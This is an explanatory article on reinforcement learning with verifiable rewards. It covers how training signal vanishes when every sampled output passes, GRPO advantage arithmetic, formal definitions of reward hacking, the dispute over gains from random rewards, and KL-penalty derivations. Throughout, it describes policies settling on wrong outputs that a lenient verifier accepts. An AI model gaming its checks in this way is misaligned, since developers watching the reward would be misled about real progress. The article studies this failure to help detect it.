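# Reward hacking that stops learning: how a policy settles on outputs its verifier cannot tell from good ones

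## What does it mean for a verifier to stop teaching?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, a scorer gives it a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The best-known way for this to go wrong is reward hacking, in which the score improves while the work gets worse. In a related but less conspicuous failure, the model settles on outputs that the scorer always passes, although many of them are wrong. Good and bad outputs then get the same top score, and because training depends on differences in score, it stops improving the model.

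### The training loop

Most research on this failure concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores outputs with a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict what people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. For a maths problem, the function compares the language model's final answer with a known one and gives a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise.

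One step of training works roughly like this. The trainer takes a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem, and samples several outputs from the model. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The verifier, which can be a program, a test suite or another model, then gives each output a verdict, usually 0 or 1. Many systems reduce the reward to those two values to make the verifier harder to game, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The trainer then compares the verdicts within the group and adjusts the policy so that outputs that beat the group's average become more probable and the rest less so.

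A popular way to do the comparison is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An output's advantage determines how much the update raises or lowers its probability. Older methods use an extra network to estimate how well the policy should do, while GRPO compares each output with others sampled for the same prompt. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs for each question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO samples so many because the advantage depends entirely on this comparison. The full training objective has other parts, such as a KL penalty on how far the policy's distribution moves from the reference policy (the model before reinforcement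 learning), but only the advantage carries information about whether an answer is right.

An output's advantage is the difference between its reward and its group's mean reward. If every output in a group gets the same verdict, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A starved step is one in which this happens in every group. The trainer still uses computing time for sampling and checking, but the reward contributes nothing to the update.

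The pass rate is the probability that the policy's output for a given prompt gets a 1 from the verifier. The trainer never observes it directly because, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out, training uses only a finite number of sampled outputs for each problem.

### What the verifier checks

The word "verifiable" suggests more certainty than verifiers provide. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a typical maths verifier as a program that extracts a substring from the output, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), groups such answer checkers separately from execution-based checkers, which run the output, using unit tests for a program or a proof checker such as Lean for a formal proof. Other verifiers are judging models,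 language models that read a response and compare it with a reference. Where no reference answer exists, as in open-ended writing or much medical advice, a judging model often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that the response should meet.

Any of these verifiers can err in two ways. It can reject a correct output (a false negative), as when a string-matching checker rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2", or it can pass an output that fails the intended task (a false positive, or accepted error). Gupta and Joshi find that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting, while human-written test suites and judging models tend to err by accepting. There are exceptions in both directions; for example, tests written by a language model erred mostly by rejecting good programs. False negatives slow training, but they cannot produce an undeserved full score, so accepted errors are the main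 concern here.

There are therefore two rewards. The verifier reward, also called the proxy reward, is the score the verifier gives, which training maximises. The true reward is the score that a faultless judge of the intended task would give. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) represent this judge as a hypothetical verifier V*. They note that V* is often too expensive to use or technically infeasible, which is why people train against something cheaper. What counts as faultless also depends on what the designer wants. If the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is already an accepted error, as Gupta and Joshi note. A checker that looks only at final answers will always pass it.

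The accepted set for a prompt contains every output the verifier passes, both correct outputs and accepted errors. The verifier does not distinguish among the outputs in this set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring as a kind of compression that puts different behaviours in one class, and gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. A verdict of 0 or 1 allows only two such classes, far fewer than a score from 0 to 100.

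### An example with sums

Suppose a developer wants a model that adds whole numbers exactly, but writes a checker that passes any answer within 10% of the right one, perhaps because an earlier, stricter checker kept rejecting good answers over formatting. One prompt asks for 412 + 389, which is 801. The checker passes every whole number from 721 to 881, so the accepted set contains 161 answers, of which one is correct and 160 are accepted errors.

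At the start, the model either adds column by column or rounds both numbers to 400 and answers 800. Column addition occasionally goes wrong. If the model forgets the carry into the hundreds column, it gets 701, which is about 12.5% too low, and the checker rejects it.

If a group of four outputs is 801, 701, 800 and 800, and the verifier scores them 1, 0, 1 and 1, the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The advantages sum to −1.15 for the two outputs from column addition, 801 and 701, and to +1.15 for the two from rounding. The update therefore makes column addition rarer, even though it produced the only correct answer in the group.

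After enough groups like this one, the model nearly always rounds. It outputs 800 four times, the verifier gives each output a 1, and the advantages are all 0. An occasional 801 also gets a 1, so the advantages stay at 0. The pass rate is about 1 and the true reward is about 0. Longer sums would not obviously help, since a six-digit number is as easy to round as a three-digit one.

The numbers are invented, but loose thresholds do occur in practice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a verification suite for coding agents in which three criteria required passes on at least 0.9 of the cases. With 13 designs to check, 12 passes earned full marks, and a circuit description with a proven counterexample got through.

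### Reward hacking, and runs that merely stall

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal definition. Take a proxy reward and a true reward, and write J for the reward a policy expects to collect. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

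so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a step back. Their illustration is a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the proxy pays only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner would rank those the other way round. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. So a proxy can leave things out and be harmless in this sense. It just usually isn't.

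The sums example fits the definition. If a model always adds by columns and gets 70% of the sums right, and the checker catches its mistakes on the rest, its verifier reward and true reward are both 0.7. If it always rounds, its verifier reward is 1 but its true reward is near 0.

Now suppose the model can barely add at the start, with 5% of its answers exactly right and most of the others far off. Learning to estimate is a real improvement for this model, and might raise its share of exactly right answers to 15%. It then stays at 15%, though an exact checker might have raised it to 95%. The true reward never fell, so nothing in the run is reward hacking in the strict sense. Skalse and colleagues state explicitly that a higher proxy reward with an unchanged true reward does not make a pair hackable, and here the true reward even rose. Yet the run ends in the same state as before, with every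 output passing, most of them wrong, and no pressure left towards exact addition.

The same checker with the same flaw produced both of these runs, so it makes sense to study them together. Egashira and colleagues call the two outcomes plateau and collapse. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then levels off below what a faultless verifier would have produced. In a collapse, the true reward falls during training, often to near zero. Both differ somewhat from over-optimisation, the pattern familiar from learned reward models, in which the verifier reward keeps climbing while the true reward peaks and then declines.

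Under the formal definition, a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward because no policy can raise it. This bears on the stalled case because the verifier's reward is constant among policies whose outputs all pass. Hackability is defined relative to a set of policies, so the verifier is technically unhackable within that set. Training against it there is safe only in the sense that it has no effect.

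### Three causes of a full score

A run is saturated when nearly all its outputs get the top verifier reward. When a run reaches this point, three different things may have happened.

A verifier commonly stops teaching because the policy has mastered the task, which is the hoped-for outcome. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, 128 times. The model passed all 128 times on 2,455 questions and at least 121 times on another 2,147. Further ordinary training on the full set raised its average accuracy over five maths benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.9%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports a similar plateau on GSM8K, a collection of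 grade-school word problems, where accuracy climbed fast and then settled at about 94–95%. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) stresses that the training signal disappears when every answer in a group is correct, just as it does when every answer is wrong, because all the answers get the same reward. The usual response is to find harder problems. For one stage of training, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a procedure that sets the starting difficulty of every task so that the model passes about half the time.

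Alternatively, the policy may have learned to produce errors that the verifier accepts, as the model with the sums did. The reward was informative for a while, but it reinforced the wrong habit along with the right one, and it stopped being informative once the wrong habit had become reliable. When Egashira and colleagues tried a tolerance of this kind on real models, the true reward stalled below the level that clean training reached.

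The check may also be too easy from the start, so that training has little to do with the model passing it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A model reads about a request that an automatic access gate has allowed or blocked, and must explain the decision by citing the features that settled it. The gate is simple enough that a program can identify those features exactly and compute the true reward of every explanation. One of the paper's verifiers ignores the explanation and checks only whether the output has the right decision word, "allow" or "block". After supervised training on the task, the model already got that word right practically every time, so the verifier reward reached 1.000 almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps were starved.

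The true reward in that run went from 0.731 to 0.714, which is within the margin of error, so the drop doesn't show that the verifier made the model worse. But the verifier kept the model from improving. Two runs trained against the exact reward from the same starting point reached 0.838 and 0.905.

A check can also become too easy during training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) deals with setups in which one model both writes and judges the outputs, so training also changes the judge. It warns of an "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost every response, whether or not it meets the requirement, and the model loses the signal it needs to improve.

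The last two causes overlap a little, since an explanation with the right decision word and the wrong reasons is also an accepted error. They differ in whether the model had to change its behaviour to reach a full score, as the model with the sums did and the model at the access gate did not.

Of the three cases, only mastery is success, but the reward curve ends as a flat line at the top in all of them. The speed of the climb doesn't help much in telling them apart. Reward reaches its maximum within a few steps when the check is easy, but also when a strong model has mastered an easy task. It can climb gradually whether the policy is learning to add or learning to estimate. Arunkumar and colleagues could tell that their reward of 1.000 corresponded to a true reward of about 0.71 because they had built an exact scorer and ran it on every output alongside the verifier. Few training runs outside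 a laboratory test have an exact scorer.

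## Why does the training signal vanish when every output passes?

A short derivation shows exactly why training depends on differences in reward. It also shows that the signal fades well before every output passes.

### The gradient as a covariance

Fix one prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ writes the output y, and let r(y) be the verifier reward. Training tries to raise J, the average of r(y) over the policy's own outputs. The gradient of J is

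$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y)\, s(y) \,\right], \qquad s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$$

The vector s(y) is the direction in which the parameters should move to make y more probable. So the formula amounts to a procedure: sample some outputs and move towards each one in proportion to its reward. But probabilities sum to 1, which means that no change of parameters can make every output more probable, and s(y) averages to zero over the policy's outputs. Subtracting the mean reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

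$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, (r(y) - \bar r)\, s(y) \,\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

The gradient is the covariance between the reward and the direction s. If every output the policy writes gets the same reward, the covariance is zero.

With a verdict of 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form. Let p be the pass rate, μ₁ the average of s over outputs that pass and μ₀ its average over outputs that fail. Only passes earn anything, so ∇J = pμ₁. And because s averages to zero, pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀ = 0. Together these give

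$$\nabla J = p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The bracket measures how much the parameter changes that favour passes differ from those that favour failures. It stays bounded as long as a small change in the parameters has a bounded effect on the network's outputs, so the gradient shrinks towards zero with p(1 − p) as p approaches 0 or 1. In the simplest case, where a policy has one parameter that controls the choice between a passing and a failing output, the bracket equals 1 and the gradient is exactly p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. It is symmetric, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gives as weak a gradient as one with a pass rate of 0.99.

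In the sums example, the checker passes both 800 and 801 as answers to 412 + 389. Both answers go into μ₁, and no term in the formula separates them. Suppose the model nearly always answers 800, occasionally 801, and once in a hundred tries 701. A faint gradient still points away from 701 and towards the average passing output, which is mostly 800. The signal that remains near saturation therefore trains the model to avoid rejection, whether or not it adds correctly.

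The policy's answers to a prompt with a pass rate of 1 can still change, because all prompts share the same parameters and other prompts may still produce gradients. A KL penalty also still applies. Neither influence depends on whether 800 is the right answer.

### The bound for rewards of any kind

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result, which covers any reward within a fixed range. For a prompt x,

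$$\lVert \nabla J(x) \rVert \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

where L is the output length, γ measures how strongly the network's token scores respond to a change in the parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs to x. A small spread forces a small gradient, whatever the average reward happens to be. A version for PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends, has an extra term that is zero at the start of each round of updates.

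For 0/1 verdicts with pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The bound is loose in this case, so the theorem is useful for its generality. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the bound falls only about threefold, while the factor p(1 − p) falls 25-fold.

Earlier work showed that gradients vanish when a policy of this type writes the same output almost every time. Razin and colleagues treat this as an unlikely special case, since language models rarely become so predictable. Their theorem also applies to a policy that writes many different outputs, provided that all of them score about the same. Varied outputs therefore don't prevent saturation. A model could explain its answer of 800 in many different ways, and the gradient would still be zero if every explanation got the same score.

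The experiments used two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the pretrained model's outputs for a considerable share of the inputs all earned almost the same reward, even though the average reward was poor. Reinforcement learning improved the rewards for these inputs only a little, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples, improved them more. Reinforcement learning also did worst relative to supervised fine-tuning on the datasets with more of these inputs.

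In controlled experiments by Razin and colleagues that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause, optimisation was still extremely slow. The usual adjustments (a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature, a bonus for varied outputs) were not enough. Adam, the standard optimiser, didn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and within the batch the inputs whose outputs get similar rewards still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. A brief phase of supervised training beforehand worked best. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them. Supervised training avoids the problem because it compares an output with a given example, so its gradient doesn't depend on differences in reward.

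The stuck inputs in these experiments had low rewards, which are easy to notice. The theorem applies equally to inputs stuck at the highest verifier reward, where the policy appears to have succeeded.

### Eight outputs at a time

If each of the eight outputs in a group passes independently with probability p, all eight pass with probability p⁸. When they do, the reward produces no update. The table gives the probability that all outputs pass for groups of eight and for groups of 64, the size DeepSeekMath used. The last column gives the information in one verdict.

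| Pass rate | All 8 pass | All 64 pass | Information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | about 0% | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 92% | 53% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.999 | 99% | 94% | 0.01 bits |

Larger groups delay the problem but require eight times as much sampling in this comparison. At a pass rate of 0.999, they hardly help.

The arithmetic applies to each prompt separately, so an average pass rate can hide how many groups are uniform. If every prompt has a pass rate of 0.9, 43% of groups of eight are all passes. If the model instead always passes on nine prompts in ten and always fails on the tenth, the average is still 0.9, but every group is either all passes or all failures.

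GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which partly compensates for a fading signal. In a group of eight with seven passes and one failure, subtracting the mean alone gives each pass +0.125 and the failure −0.875. The standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it gives each pass +0.38 and the failure −2.65. In a group with four passes and four failures, every output gets an advantage of size 1. The lone failure therefore has a much larger effect than any single output in the balanced group, and a rare mixed group still produces a sizeable update.

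When every output in a group gets the same reward, no reward differs from the group's mean, so dividing by the standard deviation has no difference to enlarge. The standard deviation is also zero, but the formula that Gupta and Joshi give includes a small constant in the denominator, so the result is zero rather than undefined. Some methods discard such groups, which saves computing time on the update but doesn't create a signal from them.

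Averaged over many groups, the strength of the normalised signal equals the average standard deviation within a group. In groups of eight outputs, that average falls from 0.46 at a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.026 at 0.99, an 18-fold drop. The drop would be 25-fold without dividing by the standard deviation, and fivefold with the division and infinitely large groups. Normalisation therefore offsets little of the loss from saturation in groups of eight, because most groups contain no failure for it to amplify.

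When scores are graded, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If a judging model gives seven outputs 0.99 and the eighth 0.98, the advantages are the same as for seven passes and one failure. The update is just as large, even if the 0.01 difference reflects a quirk of the judge rather than a real flaw.

The last column of the table comes from information theory. A verdict that passes with probability p carries, on average,

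$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. Eight verdicts at a pass rate of 0.99 together carry about 0.65 bits, against 8 bits at a pass rate of 0.5. A rare failure is highly informative when it comes. It just seldom comes. The figure is also a ceiling on what the verdict can convey about anything else, including whether the output is right. A verdict with a full bit of information might convey nothing at all about correctness, if it depends on something unrelated.

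### An accurate reward model can still be slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that saturation can affect not just crude verifiers but also a reward model that always ranks better outputs above worse ones.

A reward model's accuracy is the proportion of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. Its reward variance is the spread of its scores over the outputs that a particular policy tends to write. Accuracy doesn't depend on how large the gaps between scores are, and it may include pairs that the policy would never produce.

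Suppose a reward model gives −1 to gibberish and between 0.98 and 0.99 to every sensible answer, and always ranks answers correctly, so its accuracy is perfect. For a policy that already writes only sensible answers, the reward variance is almost zero. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the differences between sensible answers remain tiny compared with the gap between sensible answers and gibberish. For a weak policy that still writes gibberish half the time, the same reward model produces a large variance and a strong gradient. Razin and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that a reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another.

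Their main theorem is that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V to the power −1/3, where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The 2023 bound couldn't establish this by itself, because a gradient that starts out tiny might grow quickly. The new proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are also small, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

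A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One is perfectly accurate but can be arbitrarily slow at raising the true reward. The other raises it much faster, although it ranks at most a fraction 2/N of output pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs. A reward model can be this inaccurate and still identify the best output. For example, one that acts like a strict verifier, scoring the best output above the rest and all the rest equally, ranks exactly 2/N of the pairs correctly when no two outputs are truly equal in quality.

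The comparison simplifies training by giving every possible output its own adjustable number and using exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. Experiments with sampled gradients and ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance did worse than less accurate ones with higher variance. In some cases, training on a substitute reward worked better than training on the true reward, because the substitute gave the policy's outputs scores that were further apart.

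A saturated 0/1 verifier is worse for training than the slow but accurate reward model. The reward model ranks outputs correctly, so the policy still moves slowly in the right direction. The verifier with the 10% tolerance gives 800 and 801 the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

### A reward that varies for no reason

A reward can also vary a lot without guiding the policy. Suppose the verifier ignores the output and flips a fair coin. Groups then almost always contain both passes and failures, and each verdict has one bit of entropy. But the verdict is independent of the output, so its covariance with s(y) is zero and the plain policy gradient averages to zero.

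Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that when rewards are assigned by coin toss in groups of 16, the average size of an advantage is about 0.97. The policy therefore moves at nearly every step, in a random direction, whereas a constant reward leaves its parameters unchanged.

Wandering under random rewards can improve a policy, although we would expect it to be useless or harmful. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with rewards decided by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training on correct verdicts raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer placed in the required box raised it by 13.8.

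They also varied the coin's probability of giving a reward. At probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. At a probability of 0, nothing changed, which directly checks the covariance formula because every group in that run was uniform. The result at 0.001 is more surprising. If each group had 16 outputs, about 98% of the groups would have been uniform, yet the rest were enough to change the model.

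When a model mostly answers correctly, random rewards mostly go to correct answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the rewards' effect. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

With few exceptions, Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. The gains also carried over poorly to newer questions. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the training cutoff of all these models, rewards other than the true one changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The true reward did clearly better.

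### Three explanations for the random-reward gains

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of GRPO updates can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Because of this asymmetry, the expected update under random rewards is no longer exactly zero and favours whatever the model already does often.

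Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, the model wrote Python code and then made up the code's output, since it could not run it. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without only 28.0%. The share with code rose above 90% under spurious rewards. They then produced the same habit without training by forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python, which raised accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, which fits the failure of the gains to transfer.

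When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gains disappeared, although some runs still did well by chance. They offered clipping as a conjectured explanation in the June 2025 version of their paper, and as the explanation in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

Chen and colleagues trained the same model with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

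The size comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs, because under random rewards the large term averages out over many steps while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one-seventeenth as large could in principle overtake the noise after a few hundred steps. In the training runs, both groups saw models improve without clipping, although their conclusions differ. They disagree about how often this happens, which is hard to settle from a handful of very noisy runs.

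Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that the benchmark had leaked into the model's training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. Its completion rate was 0% on LiveMathBench, a benchmark newer than the model.

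To rule out leakage, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the memory explanation, proposing that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

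Part of the apparent gain may not be learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower when the question is in the official chat format, and that reinforcement learning mostly restored the accuracy these models already had without it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of random rewards did. It seems likely that the model already had the ability and that its starting score understated it.

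Chen and colleagues emphasise the strength of the model. If n of the G outputs in a group are correct, true rewards would give those n outputs a total advantage, before normalisation, of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards remove that amount on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 1.75 with 14 correct answers and 4 with 8. A model that already gets most answers right therefore loses less of this advantage and trains more smoothly.

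This is the factor p(1 − p) again, with the true success rate in place of the pass rate. It explains why random rewards disturb strong models less, but not why those models would improve, because on average the useful advantage is lost completely in either case. By the same formula, a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 also loses only 1.75, so Chen and colleagues need a further argument about which kind of mistaken verdict dominates.

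Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved under random rewards, although ordinary Llama models get worse. A smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-Math model didn't show similar gains. They conclude that contamination can't account for the effect. But they also say that both the original Llama and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500, so the comparison supports only the narrower claim that contamination alone is not sufficient. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who disagree and attribute the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In Oertell and colleagues' own runs, random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning.

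### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the benchmark problem by using synthetic arithmetic and OLMo-2, a model whose developers released checkpoints from many stages of its training. They compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly after the start of mid-training, when developers switch to selected, higher-quality data. Both learned from the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates.

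With outputs from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With outputs from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Both learners saw identical answers and rewards, so the number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded can't alone explain the difference. Leaked test questions can't explain gains on newly generated arithmetic problems either.

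The paper's averages are sounder evidence than its most striking figures. One run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but that was the best of 16, in a group whose average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing which answers are correct, so it reintroduces the information that the random reward leaves out. Because individual runs differ so widely, the averages are also easier to reconcile with the unstable runs that Wu and colleagues saw on clean arithmetic.

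In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The caveat about picking the best run applies again, but the difference is hard to explain unless the instruction prompts the model to work as it does on maths problems, and random updates sometimes strengthen those habits.

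The starting model also matters when the reward is correct. When Mao and colleagues rewarded right answers, two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. A reward can only reinforce outputs that the policy can produce, and a benchmark score is a poor guide to which outputs those are.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, because the studies differ in their prompts, their use of clipping and their models. The dispute affects how to interpret almost any experiment with a doubtful verifier. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and when such a model improves on an old benchmark, the verifier may have contributed nothing. They therefore recommend reporting a run with random rewards alongside the run with the verifier.

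## What do a verifier's verdicts reveal about the outputs it accepts?

A verifier's verdict gives some information about whether an answer is right, but none about how the outputs that pass divide into correct answers and accepted errors.

For a single prompt, let g be the probability that the policy writes a correct output that passes, and h the probability that it writes an accepted error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that with a 0/1 verifier the training objective is just the average over prompts of

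$$J = g + h$$

Moving ten percentage points of probability from correct outputs to incorrect ones that the verifier accepts leaves the objective J unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over the set of policies whose outputs always pass.

Where training ends depends on the starting policy, the path of the updates and any other terms in the objective. The effect of one such term, the KL penalty, can be calculated exactly.

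### What the KL penalty selects

With a KL penalty, training maximises for each prompt

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where β sets the cost of moving away from the reference policy. Assume that the reference policy gives every output at least a little probability, and that the trained policy can be any distribution whatever. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

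$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every output, solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any two accepted outputs have a reward of 1, so both get the same factor, which cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

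$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

If the reference policy in the sums example answers 800 nine times as often as 801, then so does the optimal policy, for every value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) therefore describes reinforcement learning at this optimum as a filter, which changes the total probability of the accepted outputs but not their relative probabilities. As β approaches zero, the probability of rejected outputs falls to zero and the policy becomes the reference policy restricted to outputs that pass. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that, among all policies whose outputs always pass, it is the closest to the reference policy in KL divergence.

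The formula is older than these papers. Li and colleagues checked it in a toy multiplication task small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. For values of β between 0.05 and 2, the share of accepted outputs that were errors stayed the same to within a hundred-millionth. This confirms the algebra for an ideal optimiser. Real training departs from the filtered model, partly because prompts share parameters and partly because a network may be unable to represent that model.

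### Two runs with the same reward curve

Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy writes a correct output 20% of the time and an accepted error 5% of the time, and that the verifier rejects the other 75%. On another prompt the figures are the other way round, with 5% correct outputs and 20% accepted errors. The pass rate starts at 25% in both cases. Dymetman gives a formula for the pass rate p that the optimal policy reaches from a starting pass rate p₀:

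$$p = \frac{p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

The share of correct outputs in the accepted set stays at four fifths in one case and one fifth in the other. The true reward is therefore p times that share.

| KL weight β | Pass rate in both cases | True reward, starting from 20% correct | True reward, starting from 5% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 48% | 38% | 10% |
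| 0.5 | 71% | 57% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 78% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 80% | 20% |

True reward quadruples for both policies and then stops rising. One policy ends up right 80% of the time and the other 20%, but both get a nearly perfect score from the verifier, so a developer who watched only the verifier reward could not tell them apart.

The level at which true reward stops is

$$\frac{g_{\mathrm{ref}}}{g_{\mathrm{ref}} + h_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

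the proportion of the reference policy's accepted outputs that are correct. The reference policy and the verifier set this ceiling together. Lowering β further has no effect on it. In the worse case, a better verifier that halved the accepted errors would raise the ceiling from 20% to 33%, and so would a better reference policy that wrote correct outputs twice as often and accepted errors no less often.

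On any one prompt, then, the filter keeps true reward at a fixed multiple of the pass rate, so the two rise together. A policy that followed the filter exactly could plateau but never collapse, and no two policies reached during training would meet the definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues. If true reward falls during training with a verifier that accepts every correct output, something other than filtering must be the cause.

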